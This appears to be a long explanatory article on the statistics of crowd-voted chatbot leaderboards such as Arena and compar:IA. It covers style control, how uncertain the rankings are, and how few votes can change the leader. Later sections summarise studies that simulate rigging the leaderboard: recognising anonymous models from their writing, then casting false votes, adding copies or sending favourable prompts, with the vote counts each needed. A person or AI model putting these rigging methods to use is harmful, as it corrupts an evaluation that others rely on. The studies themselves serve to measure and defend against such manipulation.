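The difference between a score in a 2024 screenshot and one on today's leaderboard is meaningless unless both use the same zero point. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) describes a version of the Arena ranking that fixed one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and scored the others relative to it. If Arena instead fixed the average of all listed models, an old model would lose points every time a strong new one joined. Arena has also changed its filters and weights since 2024, so part of the difference could come from these changes even if the zero point is the same.

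It is better to compare the two models using scores from a single fit. If the newer model leads by 200 points, its expected win rate is 76%. A 30-point error would put that between 73% and 79%, so it is safe to conclude that voters would usually prefer the newer model. If the lead is only 20 points and the models were never compared directly, a 30-point error could reverse their order.

A higher score also doesn't mean that people are more satisfied. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* estimates that a typical model in Arena's August 2024 battles would have beaten a typical one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, a gap of 220 points. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

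Arena could measure drift directly by permanently keeping a few unchanged models in its battles. The same researchers tested this idea on the rising share of rejections. They estimated each month's change in strictness from other models' battles and subtracted it from each model's own results, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Permanent reference models would also give old and new models a shared opponent on current prompts. Models with downloadable weights suit this role best because no developer can alter or withdraw a copy that Arena runs itself, but Arena had retired these models most often.

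## How much of a score comes from style?

Two models may give the same correct advice, one in a plain paragraph and the other under headings with key words in bold. If voters tend to pick the formatted answer, its model gains points without giving better advice. Arena's remedy, style control, estimates how strongly length and formatting are associated with winning and adjusts the scores to remove that association.

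### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method in August 2024. It measures four features of each answer: the length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it compares the two answers in a battle:

difference = (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then rescales each difference so that one unit is a standard deviation, a measure of how much that difference typically varies between battles. The rescaled differences, z₁ to z₄, go into the Bradley–Terry formula:

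log-odds that A beats B = a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four γ coefficients are estimated from the same votes as the models' strengths, a and b. A positive γ means answers with more of that feature tend to win. The style-controlled score uses only the strengths, so the gap between two models predicts the result of a battle in which both answers have the same length and formatting.

Adding answer length to the fit can separate its effect from a model's strength because each model's answers vary in length. If models do better in battles where their answers are longer than usual, the fit attributes that improvement to length. If each model always wrote answers of one fixed length, we could not use the votes to separate the two.

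In the earlier coffee-stain example, model L led model S by 70 points. Suppose L's answers are always one standard deviation longer than S's and have the same formatting. With the length coefficient of 0.249 that LMSYS found, style control attributes 43 of the 70 points to length and leaves L with a lead of 27.

### What changed in 2024

Length was by far the most important of the four features. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, worth 3 to 5 Arena points each. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, they rose to 0.111, 0.044 and 0.056, because long answers tend to contain more formatting.

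The ranks of some well-known models changed as follows:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had shared sixth place with much larger ones. The post also says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change with both controls. On hard prompts, Llama moved from fourth to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first.

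Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). It does not cover everything Arena ranks. Arena publishes versions with and without it for text, vision, search and documents, but only one version for web development, images and video. In August 2025 LMArena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search, because it had noticed that style affected votes differently there and wanted to study how. For instance, search answers contain citations, which the four features don't measure. Outside Arena, compar:IA applies style control by default, and Scale AI builds it into its Showdown ranking.

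### What wins a vote in French

The most detailed study of style in crowd votes comes from compar:IA. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner. They reconstructed the text each person could see when voting, leaving out later turns and the models' hidden reasoning. Zilinskas works for compar:IA.

They fitted the formatting features one at a time, then all five together, and finally alongside length and several measures of language. The table gives the change in the odds of winning when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival:

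| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

If two models are equally strong, raising one's odds of winning by 19% gives it a 54% win rate, and raising them by 11% gives it 53%. These figures aren't comparable with LMSYS's coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardized the plain difference between two answers, not the proportional one.

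Most of the formatting estimates shrink from left to right because the features occur together, and we can't tell from the votes how much of the shared effect comes from lists and how much from length. The estimates for bold and vocabulary variety shrink least. Variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, so it has almost nothing to do with an answer's total length. A high value could come from fluent writing or from the technical terms in a more specific answer.

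The importance of bold text seemed to vary by subject. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 64% higher odds of winning on politics and government, 44% on law, 36% on health and 15% on education. Some of these groups are small, so the exact order is uncertain. The association also varied by task, with 39% higher odds for advice, 35% for summaries and 28% for code, but no clear effect for translation. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests, which may be why they hardly mattered overall. The researchers sorted the tasks by keywords, and about a third of prompts fitted no category.

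Conversation length made a larger difference. About 11% of the votes came after two or more turns. In the fit with all the features, the figure for bold fell from 16% after a single turn to 3% in longer conversations, while the figure for vocabulary variety barely changed, from 16% to 14%. People who have seen a model follow up on their questions may rely less on how tidy its answer looks. But users decide whether to continue, so the people and prompts in longer conversations may differ from those in single-turn ones.

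Controlling for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models at least ten places in the ranking. Some models' ranks depended heavily on which features were included. GPT-5.3 rose 18 places when Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting alone and 43 when they added length and language. Yet these additions barely improved the fit, raising the share of battles in which it identified the winner from 63.5% to 64.2%. On compar:IA's live leaderboard on 27 July 2026, switching on the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

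### Emoji and tone

In 2025 Arena extended style control to emoji and tone, and called the result sentiment control. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

Very positive answers beat negative ones 78% of the time and neutral ones 64% of the time, which is the win rate a 100-point lead would give. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Arena suggests this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user asked for harshness. Once Arena controlled for tone and emoji as well as formatting, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

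Those win rates do not show how much tone itself matters, because cheerful answers may also be longer or come from better models. Arena also ran a fit that included tone and emoji but not the formatting features, and found that positive tone still had a strong effect. This is a weak test because, if cheerful answers also use more formatting, a fit that leaves formatting out will attribute the effect of formatting to tone.

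Fradkin and colleagues make a stricter comparison by holding the model, length, formatting and judged accuracy constant. A positive tone then raises the average voter's chance of choosing an answer from 50% to about 51%. Emoji raise it to between 52% and 53%, although 46% of voters would rather have none. The tone labels came from a different classifier, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the small effect suggests that much of the advantage of cheerful answers comes from other things that go with cheerfulness.

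### Does style cause the wins?

A result from Scale AI's Showdown shows why a style coefficient is hard to interpret. Showdown's style control includes loading time, and when Scale AI adjusted for length and formatting, slower answers won more often, even though people generally dislike waiting. Scale AI suggests that users associate a wait with careful thought, but says that something it didn't measure could also explain the result. For example, thinking models are slower and may also give better answers to hard questions. *compar:IA*'s developers expected the opposite bias, with fast answers seeming more fluent and reliable.

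How we explain users' votes affects the ranking. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh. This adjustment removes a bias if users reward the wait itself, but it penalizes the model for quality if they reward better answers that take longer to produce.

Length raises the same problem. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. In the coffee-stain example, style control would subtract 43 points from model L's score whether its extra sentences were padding or a warning not to use hot water.

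Fradkin and colleagues had an AI judge score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. When two answers were equally accurate and came from equally appealing models, the average voter chose the longer one 60% of the time if it was longer by one standard deviation. Judged accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain why voters prefer longer answers. But an accurate answer can be incomplete, and a longer one may include something the user needed.

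Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% higher odds among longer ones. This could be because extra sentences fill gaps in a short answer but add little to a long one, or because people notice a difference in length more when both answers are short.

An experiment could settle part of this by showing voters the same words twice, once with headings and bold and once as plain text, with the sides assigned at random. Any preference would then come from the formatting. If the effect of bold is as large as Zilinskas and colleagues estimate, about 3,000 votes with a clear winner would usually be enough to detect it. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomized trials of length and formatting, and in September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending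 that arenas run them. They predict that formatting would sway votes more in single-turn comparisons than in longer conversations. Length is harder to test because lengthening an answer means adding words, which may be useful or useless.

Fradkin and colleagues generated new answers in different styles. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro about a simulated user's tastes before it answered 100 prompts, and the tailored answers were predicted to win 68% of battles against its ordinary ones. This doesn't establish that style causes wins, because the instructions could have changed the content too, and the 68% is again a prediction, not a count of votes.

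### What style control leaves in the score

Style control removes only the effects of the features it measures. Arena's four original features do not include tone, links, flattery or vocabulary variety. On compar:IA, vocabulary variety had a larger estimated effect than bold or length. A developer who wants a higher style-controlled score therefore has a reason to work on the omitted features instead of length. This is a realistic concern, since Arena described the experimental Llama 4 Maverick as a model customized "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

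The correction also applies the average effect of style to every subject. On compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold was associated with 22% higher odds of winning across all subjects (35 Arena points), but 64% higher odds on politics (86 points). For a model with that much more bold, a single coefficient would leave 51 points of the advantage on political questions. On education, where the advantage was only 24 points, it would remove 11 too many. Arena doesn't apply the coefficients from ordinary chat to search answers, but ordinary chat also includes many kinds of answers.

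Estimates from different times and places at least have the same sign. LMArena reported in July 2025 that its style coefficients had been fairly stable. *RSI Arena*, which fitted the same four features to its own votes, found length coefficients of 0.17 in one stage and 0.39 in another. Both are compatible with Arena's 0.249, but the first is also compatible with zero.

### Should style count?

There is a good case for counting style, because people read answers as well as check them. Headings and bold can make a long answer easier to use. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants in which visual cues of this kind helped people remember and apply what they learned, though the studies tested teaching materials, not chatbots. If a company's staff will see a model's answers as it writes them, the uncorrected score is closer to what they will experience.

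The opposing view is that style distracts voters from whether an answer is correct. Surge AI, which sells human-checked data to AI developers and so has a stake in the argument, claims that Arena's voters will choose a completely made-up answer over a correct one if it looks impressive. Fradkin and colleagues' estimates contradict the extreme version of this claim. Other things being equal, the average voter chose an answer with an accuracy score of 7 over one with a score of 3 73% of the time, and almost never chose an answer that scored 0.

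Surge has a point about smaller errors. A perfect answer beat one scored 7 only 57% of the time, and by the same estimates, the answer scored 7 wins about 52% of the time if it is also one standard deviation longer. An answer scored 3 with the same extra length wins 29% of the time against a perfect one. These figures depend on the AI judge's scores, which matched a second judge's on 81% of answers when grouped into low, middle and high. Errors in those scores would make voters seem to care less about accuracy than they do.

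Experts can also favor longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in comparisons on clinical cases were systematically longer, even when they were no better on qualities that matter for patient safety.

Zilinskas and colleagues used seven sets of benchmark results to test whether removing the effect of style brings the ranking closer to tests with right and wrong answers, as it should if style were only a distraction. Across 38 models, the uncorrected ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Controlling for formatting lowered it to 0.70, and also controlling for length and language lowered it to 0.64. Formatting control lowered the correlation with the other six sets of results too, but chance could explain all seven decreases. The comparison with the index left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, whose ranks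 had changed the most on the live site.

One possible reason is that capable models also tend to format well. In Fradkin and colleagues' data, the link between a model's benchmark score and its appeal to voters weakened by about half once they accounted for the characteristics of its answers. Adjusting for style can then also remove part of the difference in capability.

Some differences in style have nothing to do with capability, though. When Scale AI collected answers through OpenAI's programming interface without asking for formatting, o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text, which voters then saw. Once Scale AI controlled for formatting, o3 rose from ninth to fifth. A customer could fix the missing formatting with one line of instructions, so the style-controlled score is more useful to someone who plans to specify the format. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings,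 because a large gap between a model's two positions shows that its rank depends on how readers treat style.

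## How certain is the order of the top models?

Whatever Arena does about style, only a few points separate its leaders. The text leaderboard for 16–22 November 2026 began as follows, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on Arena:

| Raw rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | 1 to 3 |
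| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 1 to 10 or lower |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 1 to 9 or lower |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 | 3 to 10 or lower |

The last column shows the rank spreads that Arena's rule gives for the rounded intervals of the top ten. The tenth model scored 1501, only 26 points below the first. A week later, IT之家 still listed the top two at 1527 and 1520, and both third and fourth place at 1512.

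The top model's lead varies a good deal over time. In early September, Claude Fable 5 had 1507 ± 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4, according to IT之家, and six of the top ten models had intervals compatible with first place. In mid-October, Gemini 4 Argon led by 18 points, 1525 to 1507 (杨, *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). That article treats any gap under 30 points as within the margin of error, which is far too wide a margin for models with many votes. If two models each have an interval of ±5, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 7 points.

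### How many battles would settle it?

If two models are 5 points apart, the stronger one should win 50.7% of their direct battles. After n battles without ties, the 95% margin of error on a win rate close to 50% is 1.96 × 0.5/√n. To find how many battles make that margin as small as the model's advantage, write p for its win rate and solve for n:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / (p − 0.5))² = (0.98 / 0.007195)² ≈ 18,600

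Even 18,600 battles would reveal the gap only about half the time, because the observed win rate is as likely to fall below its true value as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many battles.

| Gap | Expected win rate | Battles until the margin equals the gap | Battles for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points (first and second in September) | 50.3% | 116,000 | 237,000 |
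| 5 points | 50.7% | 18,600 | 37,900 |
| 7 points (first and second in November) | 51.0% | 9,500 | 19,300 |
| 18 points (first and second in October) | 52.6% | 1,430 | 2,930 |

Gemini 4 Carbon had only 4,262 votes against all its opponents together, so direct battles can't have settled its 7-point lead over Argon.

Battles with other opponents also help compare two models, but less efficiently. If the two never meet, the errors in both their scores affect the estimated gap. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes about 37,000 votes for each model, even if their opponents are similar in strength and already well measured. That is four times as many votes in total as direct battles would need. Arena's intervals imply a margin of error of about 11 points (√(10² + 5²)) on Carbon's 7-point lead.

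### Which places could a model hold?

Carbon's rank spread runs from first to third. The lower end of its interval and the upper end of Muse Wonder's both round to 1517, so its worst rank might be fourth if calculated from the unrounded figures.

The ends of a spread are calculated as if chance had pushed the model's score one way and every rival's the other, as Arena explains. That is unlikely, so the spreads tend to understate how certain the order of individual pairs is. For example, the intervals of Argon (1515 to 1525) and Muse Wonder (1505 to 1517) overlap, but the gap between their scores is 9 points with a margin of error of 7.8, so chance alone would rarely produce it.

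Arena also calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is even more cautious. Argon's spread runs from 1 to 4 and Claude Opus 5.5's begins at 3, so they count as tied even though Argon's whole score interval lies above Opus 5.5's.

In other respects, the intervals understate the uncertainty. Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true score, so among ten models the chance of at least one miss is about 40% if the errors are independent. Luck also affects which model ranks first. If four equally strong models each have an interval of ±10, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. New models benefit most from this because they have the fewest votes and the widest intervals.

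### Changing the leader by removing two votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, researchers at MIT and IBM looked for the smallest set of recorded votes whose removal would put a different model first. Trying every combination is impractical, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs of votes. Instead, they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models:

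contribution to the gap ≈ (y − p) × leverage

Here y is 1 if the first model in the battle won and 0 if it lost, and p is its predicted chance of winning, so an upset counts for much more than an expected result. Leverage is how strongly a result from that pairing affects the gap between the two models being compared. It is greatest when one of those two models took part in the battle, and it shrinks as they collect more votes.

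The researchers sorted the votes by this estimate, removed those that most supported the lead, and refitted the scores. They started with the models closest in score and stopped at the first reversal. Refitting confirms that each reversal is real, but the search can miss a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the order, because some votes have a large effect only in combination.

They applied the method to an Arena dataset of 57,477 votes on 64 models and found that removing two votes (0.0035%) changed the leader. The top two models were preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 from November 2023 and January 2024. In both of the removed votes, the January version had lost to a much weaker model. One voter preferred Vicuna-13B's advice on packaging Python code, and the other preferred the C++ projects that StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th, suggested for a student's CV. The paper is inconsistent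 about which version of GPT-4 led at first, but the January version must have started second, because removing a model's losses can only help it.

When the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it rated the January version's answer clearly more useful both times. The votes against that version were not necessarily mistakes. A model with a 95% chance of beating weak opponents should still lose to them 5% of the time, and removing only those losses makes its record less accurate.

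The lead must also have been tiny. If a model has n votes, mostly against opponents of similar strength, removing a loss raises its score by about 695 × p / n points, where p is the chance it had of winning that vote. The average model in this dataset had about 1,800 votes, so removing two losses with p = 0.9 adds about 0.7 points, which as a lead corresponds to a 50.1% win rate.

By the same arithmetic, removing two votes would not have changed the leader in November 2026. Removing one win over an equally strong opponent would have lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's rating by about 0.08 points, so erasing its lead would have required removing about 85 such wins.

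### Removing, reversing and adding votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to reversing votes and adding new ones. They used seven datasets that the MIT and IBM researchers had also studied, including two from sport. The table shows how many changes each search needed to put someone else first:

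| Ranking | Votes or games | Removals, MIT and IBM researchers | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena text, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Arena vision | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Arena web development | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
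| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Men's tennis, top ten | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The two searches agree on three datasets and differ on four. Ties don't explain the differences, because both research teams count a tie as one win for each side, and their counts differ even for basketball, which has no ties.

The text results can't both be the smallest possible counts for the same fit. Reversing a vote removes it and adds one for the other side. If removing two votes changes the leader, reversing the same two must also change it, yet Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed three reversals. Either the two teams' fitted scores differed slightly or the later search didn't find the most effective votes. All the counts are best read as upper limits, since a better search might find a smaller set.

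The 179 removals for web development look wrong. Between evenly matched models, reversing a vote should affect the ranking about twice as much as removing it, as it does in the vision, MT-bench and tennis rows. Twelve reversals would then correspond to about 24 removals, which is close to the 18 in the earlier paper.

Adding votes was less effective. Changing the leader took nine added votes on Arena's text data, and on the vision, web development and MT-bench data the leader stayed first even when the researchers allowed additions of up to 5%. However, their search seems to have added each possible result only once, which leaves few votes to add when a ranking has only a handful of models.

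### Why MT-bench looks sturdier

MT-bench is a set of 80 conversation questions on subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and writing. Its 58 human judges were mostly graduate students. Changing the top model from GPT-4 to Claude-v1 required dropping 92 of the 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* suggests that MT-bench's top ranking is harder to change than Arena's because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions.

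The judges' expertise can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench was also fairly sturdy with an AI judge. Changing its leader required removing 40 of 2,400 comparisons. The size of the lead also matters. When the researchers excluded the second-placed model from Arena's text data, changing the leader required removing 38 comparisons instead of two. Excluding the second to fifth models raised the number to 63.

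The percentages also exaggerate the contrast, because MT-bench has only six models and Arena has 64. As shares of all votes, MT-bench's 92 votes (2.7%) and Arena's 38 (0.07%) differ about fortyfold. But an average model takes part in about a third of the battles in MT-bench and about 3% in Arena. The 92 votes therefore equal about 8% of an average model's battles, and the 38 votes about 2%, a fourfold difference.

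### A near-tie should be easy to reverse

Both searches looked for the votes whose removal would most disrupt the ranking. Removing votes at random has far less effect. The MIT and IBM researchers removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575 in the Arena text data, and repeated this 100 times. The leader stayed first in 77 of the Arena text trials and in every trial on the other datasets.

The 23 reversals also show how close the top two models were. Removing a random 1% of votes typically shifts the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error, the usual size of the random error in an estimate. A shift that small would reverse the order in 23% of trials only if the lead was less than a tenth of its standard error. Such a lead would not be statistically significant under any reasonable test, so the data had not established the order of the two models even before the two votes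 were removed.

Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games from the data changed which team ranked first, although nobody doubts who won each game. A ranking can therefore be sensitive to a few results because the best competitors are close, even when the results are reliable.

The rest of the ranking is also much more stable than first place. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed 30 of the text votes, chosen to disrupt the overall order as much as possible, a measure of agreement with the original order fell from 1 to about 0.985. This means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models swapped order, while changing votes at random had almost no effect.

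Taking confidence intervals into account makes the results harder to change, but removing 29 votes from the text data still changed which models shared first place under Arena's interval-based ranking at the time. This is a weaker result than replacing the leader, because another model only had to join the tie.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a stricter condition, that the lower-ranked model's whole interval had to end up above the other's. Across their datasets, meeting it took about 13 times as many changes as swapping the order alone. On the text data, it took 19 removals or 12 reversals, rather than two removals or one reversal. But those figures are for 22nd and 23rd place, the neighbouring pair their procedure identified as easiest to separate, so they are a poor guide to first place.

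Deliberate vote rigging is a different matter, since someone who casts false votes can choose which results to change.

### Did scores stay inside their intervals?

Six models appear under the same name in the September and November text leaderboards. None of their scores moved by more than 4 points, and all six stayed inside their September intervals. This is good evidence that the scores are stable, because most of the November votes for four of the six were new. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, went from 2,906 votes to 22,408, and its score changed only from 1504 to 1503.

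The web development leaderboard was less stable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entered in first place in September with a score of 1797 ± 24 from 1,199 votes, according to IT之家. By late November it had 9,391 votes and a score of 1764, below its September lower bound of 1773. Kimi K3 fell from 1674 ± 11 to 1659, also outside its interval. Two versions of Qwen 3.8 Max stayed within their intervals, and one scored 1670 both times, so a shift of the whole scale doesn't explain the drops.

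Two misses out of four would be unusual if sampling noise were the only source of error. GPT-6 Astra may have been lucky at first, which is more likely for a model that enters at the top. The prompts may also have changed between the two dates. New rivals arrived in that time too, though they would not matter if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right.

But Bakshi and colleagues found that the results of individual pairs vary more than the rating model and chance together would explain. Suppose the true gap between two models typically differs by 15 points from the gap their scores imply. The score of a model that meets 50 opponents equally often would then typically shift by about 2 points if it met a different 50. The gap between two such models would typically shift by 3 points, enough to reverse the September order. More votes on the same pairs would not reduce this shift.

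Changing the list of opponents can have a much larger effect. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and its battles, 6.2% of the total, from the 57,477-vote dataset. Twenty-eight other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Removing any 6% of the votes would cause some of this movement, but a confidence interval for a fixed list of models doesn't account for changes to the list.

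The standard bootstrap also treats votes as independent, but one person may cast many votes on Arena. If each voter judged the same model ten times and those votes had a correlation of 0.05, an interval of ±5 should be only slightly wider, at about ±6.

A bias that favours one model could matter more. If voters like the way a model lays out its answers, and this raises its win rate by one percentage point, its score rises by about 7 points, which equals Gemini 4 Carbon's whole lead in November. The model's confidence interval would be no wider as a result.

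## How far can careless or dishonest votes move a model?

Some visitors click without reading, and others may want a particular model to win. Careless votes favour no particular model, so they largely cancel out, but dishonest votes for one model add up.

### Careless votes

Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, which puts A 100 points ahead. If one vote in ten is then cast at random, A's win rate falls to 0.9 × 64% + 0.1 × 50% = 62.6%, and its lead shrinks to 90 points. Careless votes make models look more alike, but on average they don't put the weaker model ahead. They also add noise, which can swap the ranks of models with similar scores.

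In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took the same 57,477 Arena votes that the vote-removal searches used, replaced a share of them with random votes, and followed the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st and Llama 2 7B stayed 21st. With 1%, none of the three moved more than two places. The five-place rise and fall look like chance among closely scored models. The researchers could not estimate what share of Arena's real votes are careless, because nobody had studied it.

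Careless votes are also hard to identify, because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" The students had unlimited time and judged specific qualities, including reasoning and writing style. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect, their agreement ranged from −12 to 27. Four students are a small sample, but the result suggests that a vote against the majority is poor evidence of carelessness.

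A person's whole voting record is better evidence of careless or dishonest voting than any single vote. Arena's September 2025 filter for arbitrary voters uses such records, though LMArena's changelog doesn't include the number of votes it removes. Such a filter works best on frequent voters, and it may also exclude sincere voters with unusual tastes.

### Recognizing the hidden models

A dishonest voter has to know which answer to vote for. Arena hides the models' names, but each model's typical vocabulary, answer length and layout can reveal which one it is.

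Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with Arena's developers to measure this risk in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They trained simple text classifiers on answers from 22 models. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers identified most of the tested models with over 95% accuracy. A model's own developer would find this even easier, because it knows far more about how the model writes.

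Newer models are recognizable too. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) tested whether a detector could tell which of two answers to the same prompt came from a particular model. On Arena prompts, it was right 91% of the time for GPT-4o, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple method based on word counts was right 71%, 85% and 89% of the time. Detection is harder in real battles because usually neither answer comes from the model the voter is looking for.

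### How many false votes does it take?

Both teams simulated attacks on copies of Arena's data. Huang and colleagues used about 1.7 million votes. They assumed their attacker could recognize the promoted model with 95% accuracy, and the attacker voted only when that model seemed to be present. Cho and Kim used about 140,000 votes from 2025, and their attacker also voted against the top three models.

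| Simulation | Promoted model | Change in rank | False votes | Battles opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Cho and Kim | o3 | 5th to 2nd | 243 | 2,000 |
| Cho and Kim | o3 | 5th to 1st | 3,066 | 22,200 |
| Cho and Kim | Llama 4 Scout | 45th to 1st | 8,871 | 64,700 |

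The attacker has to open many more battles than it votes in, because Arena chooses the models in each battle. In the first simulation, the attacker opened about 66 battles for every vote needed to bring Claude to first place.

Huang and colleagues say that moving a leading model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but two of their results exceed that. Raising GPT-4o mini from fourth to third took 1,236 votes, and pushing GPT-4o from third to fourth took 3,125. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had received fewer votes. Raising the lowest-ranked model by four places took 381 votes.

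Making models harder to recognize would not always greatly increase the number of battles an attack needs. To bring o3 to first place, Cho and Kim's attacker needed 22,200 battles with their best detector and 26,400 with a crude one that only counted characters. The difference was larger for Llama 4 Scout, for which the attacker needed 64,700 battles with the best detector and 109,100 with the crude one.

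### Votes in battles between other models

False votes can help a model that isn't in the battle. Suppose model C is 5 points ahead of model T and has 1,000 votes, mostly against opponents of similar strength. If 20 false votes favor a third model, D, over C, C's score drops by about 7 points and T moves ahead. D's score rises a little, which also helps any model that has done well against D.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared rigging votes only in battles that include the promoted model with rigging votes in every battle. With around 190 models on Arena, they estimated that any one model would appear in about 1% of battles. Using 1.7 million real votes, they simulated attacks to promote six models, including Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 13B. With 20,000 new battles, an attacker who rigged votes only when the promoted model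 appeared raised it by about four places on average, while one who used every battle raised it by about ten.

In one test, the promoted model rose five or six places without appearing in any of the new battles. The ten-place gain took 20,000 votes, or about 1.2% of the existing total, although the paper's summary describes the method as needing only "hundreds". That gain also came from an ideal case, in which the attacker recognized every model. When half of the battles stayed anonymous, a gain of about ten places shrank to between four and six.

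Oyarhoseini and colleagues improved on the method by choosing each vote for its effect on the gap between the promoted model and the rival next to it. Moving a model into or out of a group at the top took about 74 votes on average across their datasets, compared with 92 for the earlier strategy. Most of those datasets are far smaller than Arena's full record.

### False votes, copies and favourable prompts

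In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig and colleagues ran the widest set of tests, using the same votes on 55 models as in their test of copies. They compared copies, false votes, and prompts that suit the promoted model. All three methods exploit known weaknesses of the Borda count.

| Method | Most added | Largest gain | Models that rose more than ten places |
|---|---|---|---|
| False votes, recalculating scores each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places | 23 |
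| False votes, using a simpler rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places | 21 |
| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places | not given |
| Favourable prompts | 10,000 prompts | 15 places | not given |
| Copies and favourable prompts together | 10 copies and 10,000 prompts | 45 places | 9 |

The simpler voting rule worked better near the top of the ranking. It brought 15 models into the top five, while the method that recalculates the scores brought in eight. It also requires the attacker to recognize only the promoted model.

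The 45-place gain is an extreme case. Only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places under the combined method, fewer than under false voting alone. The 45-place gain also required new entries on the leaderboard and a very large number of prompts, so an ordinary voter couldn't produce it.

Choosing prompts that favour a model is the hardest method to object to, because every vote can be sincere. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, someone can send Hungarian prompts to Arena and vote for the better answer. In the simulation, Hungarian prompts raised Reka Core from 33rd to 18th, and Croatian prompts raised Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd. Some models moved after only 500 added prompts.

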